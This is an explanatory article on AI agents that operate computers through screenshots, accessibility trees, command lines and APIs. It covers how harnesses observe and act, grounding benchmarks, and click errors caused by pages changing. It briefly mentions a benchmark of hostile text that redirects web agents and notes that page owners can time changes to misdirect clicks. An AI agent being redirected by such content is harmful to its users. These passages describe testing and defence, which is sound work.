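# AI agents that operate computers through screens, code and APIs

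## How a language model comes to act on a computer

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in recent versions images, and writes text in reply. It cannot open a file, press a button or send a message unless engineers connect it to other software that carries out what it writes. A computer-use agent is a model connected in this way and run in a loop. In each round, the model receives a picture or description of what the computer is doing, writes an action, and receives the result. People use these agents to fill in forms, work through spreadsheets, order groceries and fix bugs in software.

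Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a file from draft.txt to final.txt. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the request, a description of the available actions and a screenshot. The model answers with text that includes an instruction, in a fixed format, to right-click 412 pixels from the left and 230 from the top. The harness extracts the instruction, moves the pointer and right-clicks, which opens a menu. The harness then takes a new screenshot, adds it to the record of the run so far and sends everything back to the model, which now writes an instruction to click "Rename". A few turns later the file has its new name, and the model writes a closing message with no action in it, which ends the run. Each turn of the loop is called a step, and the full record of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

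Microsoft's instructions for developers describe the same cycle and call the model's output "suggested actions", which the developer's own code then executes. Nothing the model writes has any effect until the harness executes it, so engineers can program the harness to ask for confirmation before deleting something. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also uses execution to define the field. It excludes chatbots that only tell a person what to do, but includes a model that writes a script if an interpreter then runs the script to operate the software.

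A few terms recur in every description of these systems:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface (GUI) | The windows, buttons and menus through which people operate software | Clicking "Save" in a word processor |
| Command line (CLI) | An interface that takes typed commands and answers with text | Typing `ls` to list the files in a folder |
| API | A set of operations that a program offers to other programs | A phone app requesting tomorrow's forecast from a weather service |
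| Harness | The software that gathers observations, carries out actions and keeps the history | Code that turns the text "click 412, 230" into a real click |
| Observation space | Everything the harness can show the agent | Screenshots and the output of programs |
| Action space | Everything the agent can do | Clicking, typing, scrolling and running a Python script |

The people who build the harness choose the model's observation and action spaces, and this choice changes the steps a task requires. With screen actions, renaming a file takes several clicks, with a screenshot after each. On a command line, it takes one command, `mv draft.txt final.txt`, and no screenshots.

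### What the agent cannot observe

Researchers describe the loop in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. They treat it as a partially observable decision process. At time $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything about it. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The action helps to bring about a new state $s_{t+1}$, which gives rise to the next observation. In the simplest version that Sager and colleagues set out, the agent chooses on the basis of the current observation and the user's instruction $i$:

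$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and the sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action according to those probabilities. An agent with this policy has no memory. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, use a policy over the whole history instead:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

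The second formula describes a language model almost literally. The context $c_t$ is the text and images in the model's input, including the user's instruction, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over what it writes next.

On a computer, the observation $o_t$ leaves out much of the state $s_t$. A screenshot may show only the window in front, while the state also includes the windows behind it, programs that keep running after their windows close, every file on the disk and, once the agent goes online, the contents of other people's servers. Two different states can therefore look the same. After an agent presses "Send" and the mail window closes, the screen may look the same whether the server delivered the message or rejected it. A folder may also already contain a file named `final.txt` that the agent hasn't seen, and on many systems `mv` overwrites it without warning.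 An agent can handle this only by taking extra actions to check (opening the "Sent" folder, listing the directory first) and keeping what it learns in its context.

The computer's state can also change without the agent doing anything, such as when an email arrives. Sager and colleagues found that research agents commonly take screenshots only after they act, as if nothing changed between actions.

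### Text channels made for one job

The first agents built from large language models avoided most of this difficulty because their builders gave them a small text interface for a single purpose. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer long questions by browsing the web. At each step, the harness gave the model a text-only summary containing the question, the text of the page at the current cursor position and some other information. The model had to reply with one of ten commands. Eight let it search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase in the page, quote a passage, scroll down, scroll up, jump to the top or go back. The other two ended the browsing, either to write an answer or to skip answering because the question was nonsensical or controversial.

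Any other text was an invalid action, which the harness ignored but still counted toward the maximum number of actions. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was the summary. Quoting mattered because, once browsing ended, the model composed its answer from the question and the passages it had collected. None of the ten commands typed anything into a web page, so the model could read the web but had almost no way to change anything on it.

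GPT-3 had no way of knowing the format of the browser's commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by people using a graphical version of the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. An agent for spreadsheets would have needed a different interface and presumably another round of demonstrations.

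Four years earlier, *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a far more general interface, a platform on which agents did web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions in ordinary language and demonstrated the answers on real websites. The researchers stored the network traffic so that an agent could practise on an offline copy. According to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), the agent was a convolutional network, a design suited to images. It took in both the pixels and structured data about the page, and it output generic actions such as a click at a coordinate or a key press. The platform's miniature artificial web pages, MiniWoB, grew into the test suite MiniWoB++ in 2018.

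Agents could use the screen, mouse and keyboard well before WebGPT, but the results were modest. Although Shi and colleagues' agents completed a range of the tasks, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes their paper's assessment that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". Among other things, these agents lacked a large language model's general knowledge of what forms, menus and instructions mean.

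### Reasoning and tool use

Meanwhile, work on language models improved how the agent chose its actions inside the loop. Yao and colleagues also used a purpose-built channel, but a narrower one than WebGPT's. Their Wikipedia interface had three commands: one returned the first five sentences of an article, another returned the next sentence that contained a given phrase, and the last submitted an answer. Their new idea was to let the agent choose from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ordinary actions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of everything one can write in language. An item from $\mathcal{L}$, called a "thought", changes nothing on the computer and returns no observation, but it joins the context, where it can guide the next choice. A typical thought splits the question into parts, notes what the last search found, or proposes a different search term.

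ReAct trained no model for its main experiments. It gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a handful of worked examples to continue in the same manner. Writing out thoughts helped the model only slightly on two sets of questions. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several articles, it got 27.4% correct with thoughts and 25.7% without them. On Fever, where the task is to check a claim, it got 60.9% with thoughts and 58.9% without them. The model did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 29.4%, when it reasoned without access to Wikipedia.

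Yao and colleagues' manual review of a sample of HotpotQA attempts is more instructive than the scores. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also look things up. With lookups, 47% of the failures came from bad reasoning, including cases in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from useless search results. The method did much better on tasks that consist mainly of acting. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat agents trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These results are better evidence for the approach than the Wikipedia scores, and they meant that a new channel no longer needed a large set of demonstrations.

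*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) trained a language model to use tools through APIs. The model learned which API to call, when to call it, what arguments to pass and how to use the result in the text that followed. Training needed only a few demonstrations for each API, and the tools were a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Today's tool calls divide the work in the same way, with the model naming an operation and its arguments and the harness carrying it out. But a person still had to supply every tool, and Toolformer's model could not use anything that lacked an API.

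### The move to general interfaces

On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic announced a public test version of a model that works from screenshots, moves a cursor, clicks and types, offering it to developers in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*. A companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, explains that developers had until then "made tools fit the model", while Anthropic wanted to "make the model fit the tools". The company had trained the model on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

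The first version completed about 15% of the tasks on a standard test where people complete over 70%, and it had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. It worked from separate screenshots rather than video, so it could miss a notification that appeared and vanished between two of them, which is a practical example of the hidden state problem. During one demonstration it clicked the wrong control, stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

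OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent hands control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the underlying model works. At each turn, the harness adds a screenshot to the context, the model reasons in text about current and past screenshots and actions, and then it clicks, scrolls or types. The reasoning step is essentially the "thought" in ReAct. OpenAI's argument for working through the screen was that an agent with a mouse and keyboard can use the large amount of software that has no API suited to agents.

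OpenAI's Operator descends directly from earlier research on agents. Its credits list Reiichiro Nakano, the first author of WebGPT, among the research leads and Shunyu Yao, the first author of ReAct, in the core team. In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, one of the developers, said in an interview that the codename for the agent's computer-use part was "World of Bits 2".

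The command line became a general interface for agents in the same months. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a coding agent that runs in a terminal, where it reads and edits files, writes and runs tests, and uses other command-line tools. OpenAI released a counterpart, Codex CLI, on 16 April (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*). Its code is open, so Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, could quote the prompt sent to the model on every run. The prompt lists some of the agent's abilities, including running shell commands, editing code and requesting the user's approval. It also describes the agent as working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions from affecting anything outside.

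Programmers built these agents for programming, but an agent with a terminal can use any installed program that accepts typed commands. Because the commands and replies are both text, the model doesn't have to locate anything on a screen. It can't use a terminal to operate a program that has only windows and buttons, so developers combined terminal access with control of the screen. VentureBeat reported that in April 2026 OpenAI gave its Codex desktop app the ability to launch, click on and type into other applications on the user's machine.

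### One product in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of business customers on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that the company presented computer use as a central feature, and quotes its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the model handles spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Brockman was promoting his company's product, and the accompanying video was staged. The developer documentation is more specific about what the model can observe and do.

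In sample code from OpenAI, the harness offers the model a single tool, which runs Python on a desktop that stays open between calls. The model can write code to capture the screen and return the image, move the mouse and type through PyAutoGUI (a library for controlling the pointer and keyboard), or compute something and return the answer as text. In the tool's description, OpenAI instructs the model to look at the screen before taking any action and again after "a short group of actions", so one step may include several clicks. OpenAI also provides a JavaScript version for work in a browser. In both versions, the developer's harness has to keep the session open, enforce limits on execution and apply the permission rules.

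Companies can also rent the harness. OpenAI's *Agents API* provides the Codex harness as a hosted service, in which an agent can run code, edit files and connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. In an example session from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has one MCP connection and web search, and can delegate parts of the task to up to four subagents at a time.

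Such an agent's observation space includes screenshots, program output, files, search results and responses from other services. Its action space is open-ended, unlike WebGPT's list of ten commands, because a model that can write Python can compose actions that nobody listed beforehand. Limits on its actions therefore have to come from the harness and from the accounts and machines the agent can reach. OpenAI gives businesses controls that let administrators restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications and manage its uploads and downloads. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Codex products can also require a person's approval before a consequential action.

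## What the agent sees: screenshots, interface trees and program output

An agent receives all its information about the computer as tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input. A token of text is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and images are converted into tokens too. Processing tokens takes time and money, and a model can take in only a limited number at once (its context window). Whoever builds the harness therefore has to choose whether to show the agent the picture on the screen, a list of the controls in the window, the text that programs print, or some mixture. Each option leaves out information the agent may need.

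### One form in two encodings

The developer guide from OpenAI includes a practice page for making visitor badges. In a screenshot it is an almost empty white page, with the word "Name" near the top left, a blank box beside it and a small button labelled "Create badge". Before the model can type anything, it has to judge where in the image the box is. As a short tree, the same page looks roughly like this:

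```
page "Visitor badge"
  textbox "Name"          [ref=name]
  button  "Create badge"  [ref=save]
```

The labels in brackets are references, so the model can output "click save" and the harness will find the button without needing coordinates. The tree takes a few dozen tokens, while a screenshot takes a thousand or more, nearly all of which represent blank parts of the page.

If the agent types "Mira" into the box, a new screenshot shows the name, but rereading the page through OpenAI's sample code returns the same output as before. The code collects the page's text and a fixed list of the two controls, neither of which includes typed input. A fuller tree would give the current value of each box. With this code, the agent can confirm the name only after it clicks the button and the page displays "Badge ready: Mira".

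### Screenshots

To take a screenshot, the harness copies the pixels on the display and sends them to the model as an image file. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide the image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and each square becomes one token. An image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high therefore costs

$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil \text{ tokens,}$$

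where the brackets mean rounding up. A common 1920 × 1080 screen makes 69 × 39 squares, or 2,691 tokens. Only the size counts, so an empty desktop costs as much as a crowded spreadsheet. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* works with squares of 32 by 32 pixels and a multiplier of 1.2, which comes to 1,229 tokens for a 1024 × 1024 image.

Screenshots of very large screens must be scaled down. Recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image, which reduces a 4K screen (3840 × 2160) to 2576 × 1449. For older Claude models, the same screen is reduced to 1456 × 819. Small text and small controls are affected most. In an example from Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen is about 5 pixels wide after the harness reduces the image to 1280 × 720. A zoom action recovers some of the detail by letting the model select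 a region of the screen, which the harness returns at higher resolution as an additional image.

Even a high-resolution screenshot omits whatever isn't on the display, such as the rest of a long page. Other omissions are harder to spot. For example, the operating system draws some drop-down menus itself, so a harness that captures only the browser's page misses them. Anthropic notes that the agent then appears to be failing the task when the actual problem is that it can't see the menu.

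An agent may also act without getting a new picture. In the current version described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* reference, only the screenshot and zoom actions have to return images, and a click or keystroke can return just "OK". That reply means the harness sent the action, and the agent learns its effect only from the next screenshot.

### Numbers drawn on the controls

Set-of-marks is one way to help a model refer to things in an image. The harness draws a numbered box around each control, and the model answers with a number. To do this, the harness first needs to know where the controls are. OSWorld, a widely used collection of desktop tasks from 2024, included a set-of-marks baseline that took the controls from the accessibility tree and converted the chosen number back into a screen position. A control missing from the tree gets no number, even if it is plainly visible.

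*OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared marked screenshots with plain ones on a sample of tasks. Drawing the marks added no significant delay. Agents generally needed fewer steps with the marks, except in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress, where marked screenshots tied for the most steps.

### Page structure and accessibility trees

A browser keeps a complete internal record of each web page, called the document object model (DOM). A harness can send the DOM to the model as HTML, the code used to write web pages, but much of that code concerns layout and scripts. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a test of how web agents respond to hostile text, leaves out full HTML because it uses far more tokens than a screenshot or an accessibility tree.

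The accessibility tree is the structured list of controls that operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers and similar aids. Each entry has a role (button, text box), a name, and often a value, a state such as "checked", and the operations it supports. The number of tokens it takes up depends heavily on the format the harness uses. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one window of the note-taking program Obsidian took 30,526 tokens in the XML format that OSWorld 2.0 supplies and 1,237 in the paper's own compact version. By the formula above, a full 1920 × 1080 screenshot falls between the two. The compact version drops empty containers, merges repeated text and summarises long runs of similar entries. The harness keeps the full records, so the model can still search for a control that the compact version omits.

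Capturing an interface tree also takes time. In *OSWorld-Human*, the harness took much longer to generate the tree for programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite.

What a tree contains depends on what each application's programmers decide to expose. If a program paints its own content onto a blank canvas, as drawing programs and many games do, the tree may contain only one large, empty rectangle. It may include only the visible rows of a long list. A button with a bin icon and no label can appear as an unnamed button, and colours and icon shapes usually don't appear.

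The tree can also contain too much. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) found in *A11y-Compressor* that the trees they examined included invisible elements and listed the same control under several tags. Pop-ups caused trouble because the tree listed them on the same level as the page they covered. In one task, a privacy notice blocked a flight-booking page. With the plain tree, the agent didn't realise the notice was in the way and kept trying to use the page behind it. With a screenshot, it recognised the notice but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps.

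### Reporting only what changed

After an action, most of the window is usually the same as before. The harness in *Hybrid Computer Use* therefore compares the new tree with the last one the agent received and returns only the differences. For the badge form, the report after typing would look something like this:

```
effect: textbox "Name" [ref=name]   value: "" → "Mira"
```

The report also lists windows that opened, closed or came to the front. It distinguishes "no visible change" from "unknown", which means the harness can't determine whether the action had an effect. With this report, the agent doesn't need to check the screen separately after every action. When given written instructions for the interface, GPT-5.4 accepted the default report in 87% of its calls that acted through the interface tree. If the program has replaced a control since the agent last looked, the harness rejects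 the action rather than picking another control with a similar name.

A comparison of two trees can only find changes that the trees contain. Wang and colleagues recorded GPT-5.4 typing "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP. The tree didn't include the new value, so the agent took a screenshot, saw the word in the field, and then pressed "OK" using the button's reference in the tree.

### The output of programs

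When an agent runs a command or a script, the harness returns the text the program printed, any error message, and usually an exit code, which is zero if the program reports success. Text output is exact and often very short, but one careless command may print a whole log file. The instructions that come with *Hybrid Computer Use* tell the agent not to dump entire help texts into its context.

Errors are often the most useful output, because a message such as "no such file" can show the agent what to fix. Success is harder to interpret, because many commands, such as `mv`, print nothing when they work. Empty output and a zero exit code mean only that the program detected no error, so the agent may still have renamed the wrong file.

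Wang and colleagues warn that some harnesses on Linux end every process a command started as soon as the command returns. An agent can launch a graphical program, get its command line back, and never see a window because the harness has already ended the program. A script that reads an open document from disk can also miss unsaved changes, because the program holds its own copy. Wang and colleagues instruct the agent that "Accepted input is not evidence" and that it should check each result in a suitable way, such as parsing a saved file, rereading a setting, or taking a screenshot if the question is about appearance.

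### Changing only the observation

To test how much this choice matters, Takeshita and colleagues ran one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 358 OSWorld tasks and varied its input. They allowed 15 steps and counted a task as done if either of two attempts succeeded.

| What the model received | All 358 tasks | Email (Thunderbird) | Documents (Writer) | Spreadsheets (Calc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
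| Plain accessibility tree | 15.6% | 26.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Tree lines chosen by a smaller model | 15.1% | 13.3% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Compressed tree | 20.7% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 4.3% |

The plain tree more than doubled the success rate, and the compressed tree did even better with about 22% of the plain tree's tokens. Some of the compressed tree's extra gain comes from rules that Takeshita and colleagues wrote by hand for the layouts of particular applications, so a program without such rules would probably benefit less. The email column is based on only 15 tasks. On the 93 tasks that involved several applications, all four versions scored 10.8%, which suggests that something other than the observation limited the model.

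These are low scores from a fairly small model, and much of the screenshot's disadvantage may come from imprecise mouse control. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of risky behaviour on computers, uses only screenshots because they save tokens and preliminary experiments suggested they were generally enough for its tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026) also relies on screenshots in its main tests, because interface trees vary in coverage and noise across operating systems.

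Other comparisons isolate the effect of the observation less well. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hospital paperwork in simulated record systems and insurers' websites, and agents given interface trees generally did better than those given screenshots. But the agents with trees also clicked by reference instead of by coordinate, so the two groups differed in how they acted as well as in what they saw. The trees also contained tidy, stable identifiers that real hospital software rarely exposes.

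In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 calendar runs with the interface tree alone and 9 of 105 with the tree plus a screenshot. The difference isn't statistically significant. However, with so few successes, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

The best evidence for a stronger model is an experiment in *Hybrid Computer Use* with GPT-5.4 on 361 OSWorld tasks. Removing the interface tree lowered the score from 65.6% to 62.8%. Removing the screen raised it to 66.1%, a change within the variation between runs. Each removal also took away the matching actions, and the agent could always use code instead. Even so, the loss of about three points is far smaller than the gap between tree and screenshot for Qwen3-VL-32B. A capable model with several ways to inspect a computer seems to depend much less on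 any one of them.

### Fitting a long run into the context

Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so well under a hundred screenshots can fill a 200,000-token context window that also holds instructions and text.

The simplest remedy is for the harness to keep the few most recent images and replace older ones with a short note that an image was there. Doing this at every step is expensive, because Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price for input that exactly repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and any edit to the history breaks the match. Anthropic suggests keeping three screenshots by default and deleting older ones in batches of 25. The agent's own text stays in the history, but the agent loses any detail it saw in a deleted screenshot and never wrote down, such as an order number from 40 steps ago.

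With several recent Claude models, removing an earlier screenshot from the request also invalidates the model's stored reasoning from every later turn. Anthropic now advises developers to leave the history intact on their side and let its servers clear old results.

On longer runs, a model summarizes the whole history when the context is nearly full, and the agent continues with the summary and a few recent screenshots. WebGPT's text summary at each step served a similar purpose. Anthropic suggests prompting the model to include the user's instructions word for word, along with failed approaches, finished items and the next step, because agents drift from the task if they lose their instructions and may repeat failed approaches that aren't recorded. A summary can still omit details that turn out to matter later.

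A harness can also store information outside the context. *Tactile* (2026) gives the model a compact list of possible targets and saves the full observation elsewhere for replay and debugging. Notes that the agent writes for itself are more directly useful during a run. Bedi and colleagues gave their agents a scratch space and showed them its contents at every step. Many tasks required the agent to use a detail from a patient's record later, on an insurer's website. Agents often failed to note such details. A person would have gone back to the record to look, but the agents rarely did and frequently ran out of steps.

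## Mouse and keyboard actions, and finding the right place to click

A model operates a graphical interface with a short list of actions, and the harness turns each one into the signals a real mouse or keyboard would produce. OpenAI's computer tool has nine:

| Action | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| `click`, `double_click` | Presses and releases a mouse button at a given point |
| `move` | Moves the pointer without pressing, for example to open a menu that appears on hover |
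| `drag` | Holds the button down while moving the pointer through a list of points |
| `scroll` | Turns the wheel at a given point |
| `type` | Enters a string of text |
| `keypress` | Presses a key or a combination such as Ctrl+S |
| `wait` | Pauses, for example while a page loads |
| `screenshot` | Captures the screen and changes nothing |

Anthropic's current list has 17 actions, mainly because it has separate entries for actions such as right-clicking, triple-clicking, and pressing or releasing the mouse button. It also includes zoom. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends the code-running tool described earlier and keeps the nine-action tool as an alternative.

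Actions with the same name can behave differently. Anthropic's `type` enters text wherever the keyboard focus is, so the agent normally clicks a field first. In Google's sample code for its Gemini models, the harness selects and deletes the field's contents before typing. If a box already contains "Anna" and the agent types "Mira", the result could be "AnnaMira" with Anthropic's action and "Mira" with Google's sample code.

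### One full cycle

An exercise in OpenAI's documentation walks through the whole cycle using a made-up web page. The page has the heading "Parcel pickup", the line "Order #1042 is ready" and a control labelled "Show pickup details". The user wants the locker number and pickup code, which appear only after a click on that control. OpenAI calls the part of the harness that operates the browser the driver.

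1. The model requests a screenshot, and the driver returns an image of the page, 1024 pixels wide and 768 high.
2. The model finds the control in the image and requests a left click at a point $(x, y)$.
3. The driver checks the request. It allows only screenshots and plain left clicks, and it asks the browser which rectangle the control occupies. If the rectangle's top left corner is $(x_0, y_0)$, its width $w$ and its height $h$, the click must satisfy $x_0 \le x < x_0 + w$ and $y_0 \le y < y_0 + h$.
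4. Immediately before clicking, the driver gets the rectangle again and repeats the test, in case the page has changed. Then it clicks.
5. The page unfolds to show "Locker 18. Pickup code: 6249." and the model receives a new screenshot.
6. The model writes its answer, with no further action, and the run ends. The script then checks in the browser that the details are open before it reports success.

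The driver can be this strict because the programmer knew in advance which control the agent should click. A general-purpose harness doesn't have that information, so it has to rely much more on the model to click in the right place.

### How a model gives a location

Claude models give a location in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. Gemini models use a grid of 1000 by 1000 whatever the size of the screen, and the harness converts the answer:

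$$x_{\text{screen}} = \frac{x}{1000} \times W, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = \frac{y}{1000} \times H$$

If a model gives positions on a grid of 1000 by 1000 units, the answer (450, 120) becomes the point (648, 108) on a screen 1440 pixels wide and 900 high. With the grid, the model doesn't need the screen's dimensions. The grid is slightly coarse on large screens, since one unit covers almost 4 pixels on a screen 3840 pixels wide.

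The third option is a reference, such as `save` in the visitor badge form. A reference can still work after the button has moved, but it exists only for controls that the harness has listed.

When a model gives pixel coordinates, shrinking the screenshot also magnifies its errors. The earlier checkbox is 16 pixels wide on a 3840-pixel-wide screen and about 5 pixels wide in a 1280-pixel-wide image. The harness must multiply the model's coordinates by 3840/1280 = 3, which triples any error. If the model aims for the middle of the checkbox and is off by 3 pixels in the image, the click lands 9 pixels from the middle on the real screen. It misses, because the checkbox extends only 8 pixels to each side. An error of 2 pixels would become 6, and the click would still hit the checkbox.

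If the harness does not scale the coordinates back up, a click meant for the centre of the screen, at (1920, 1080), lands at (640, 360). Anthropic advises developers to look at the pattern of misses. Clicks that are consistently off in one direction suggest a mismatch between the image and the coordinates. Clicks that land close to the target suggest that the target is too small or has lost detail. If the agent clicks the wrong control, the instruction may be ambiguous or a similar control may be nearby.

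For small targets, Anthropic suggests enlarging the interface, using keyboard shortcuts instead of clicking, or letting the model zoom. Zooming lets Claude see a checkbox more clearly, but Claude still gives coordinates in the full screenshot, where each pixel corresponds to three on the real screen.

### From specialist grounding models to general ones

Grounding means turning a description of a control, such as "the Save button", into a place on the screen. In 2024 the usual way to improve it was to train a specialist model. Researchers trained SeeClick, UGround and OS-Atlas on large collections of screenshots in which each piece of text was paired with a position. According to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), UGround's training set had about 10 million examples. An agent could then divide the work between models. In *Agent S2* (2025), one model decides what to click and describes it in words, and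 a grounding model supplies the coordinates.

The early tests were fairly easy. ScreenSpot (2024) has 1,272 instructions for phone, web and desktop screenshots. A second version corrected ambiguous and wrong labels, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). In *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) objected that the original ScreenSpot used screenshots cropped to a small area. They asked people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB to capture their whole screens during ordinary work and mark the targets.

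The resulting test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The model passes an item if the point it gives falls inside the marked rectangle. On average the target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen, 0.07% is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide, and many toolbar icons are smaller.

| System | Year reported | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
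| UGround (7B) | 2025 | 16.5% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2025 | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with guided search | 2025 | 48.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight | 2025 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 2026 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 2026 | 92.7% |

In the guided search, GPT-4o, a general model, first predicts which part of the screen is likely to contain the target. It can use common interface patterns, for instance that a "new" button is often near the "delete" button. The harness crops the image to that area, OS-Atlas looks for the target there, and GPT-4o checks the result. This raised the score from 18.9% to 48.1% without further training, so the size of the image must have caused a large part of OS-Atlas's difficulty. Cutting up the screenshot may not be enough on its own, though, since Anthropic tried splitting screenshots into tiles for Claude and found no consistent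 improvement.

The 2026 scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. All three models are general-purpose, yet even without tools they scored far higher than the previous year's specialist models, including OS-Atlas with its guided search.

Even with 92.7% accuracy, an agent that had to hit ten targets of this difficulty in a row would hit all ten on the first try in about 47% of attempts, assuming each click is independent. With GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%, it would do so in about 7%. Real tasks are usually easier, since most buttons are larger and an agent can notice a miss and try again. But ScreenSpot-Pro tests single clicks on still images, with instructions that identify exactly one target, while in ordinary use the agent also has to decide what to click.

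### Several actions in one step

A model can return several actions at once, which the harness carries out in order. In one of OpenAI's examples, the batch is a click on a search field at (405, 157) followed by typing "penguin". Filling in five fields this way takes ten actions, which the model can return in one run instead of ten. This saves output tokens, and it saves time because the model may need seconds to choose an action that the harness carries out almost instantly.

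Batching actions is risky because the model chooses the later ones without seeing the effect of the earlier ones. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure and report the skipped actions to the model. This helps only if the harness can detect the failure. The operating system treats a click in the wrong place as valid, so the harness goes on to type the text into whichever field has focus.

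Anthropic recommends batching actions that don't depend on each other's visual results, such as filling in several fields of a form that is already visible. It advises against batching when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from an error. Claude typically ends a batch with a screenshot, and if it doesn't, the harness can attach one.

### When the screen changes before the click

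A click can also go wrong when the model has chosen the right control and given its exact position. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the Forbes homepage. The agent takes a screenshot of the loaded page and decides to click on part of it. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads and covers that part. The harness then clicks the advertisement instead, and the browser leaves the site.

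Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent takes the screenshot, $s_u$ the state when the harness carries out the action, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ the control or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes wrong when

$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

A person would usually see the advertisement appear and not click. The agent sees nothing between screenshots, and it has no standard way to freeze a web page while the model generates its next action. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on constructed and real pages and found the weakness widespread. They also point out that someone who controls a page can deliberately time such changes.

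References protect against some of these changes, since a button that moves keeps its reference. They don't help if the information on the page changes. For example, an agent with a spending limit may decide to buy something at the displayed price, but the price may rise before the agent presses "Confirm". The click still lands on the button, but the purchase now exceeds the user's limit.

The usual remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues have the harness record changes to the page's structure and layout while the model is choosing an action. If a change could affect the action, the harness cancels it and notifies the user. This shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but doesn't eliminate it.

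On a desktop there may be no page structure to monitor. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) puts the delay at more than three seconds and proposes taking a new screenshot before each click and comparing it with the old one. Comparing the whole screen picks up irrelevant changes, such as a ticking clock or a blinking cursor, but comparing only the area around the click misses new windows elsewhere. The proposed defence therefore combines several checks, including one on the list of open windows.

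OpenAI's parcel driver refuses to click if the control has moved, because the second test fails. If an advertisement covered the control without moving it, the control's rectangle would stay the same and the click would pass that test.

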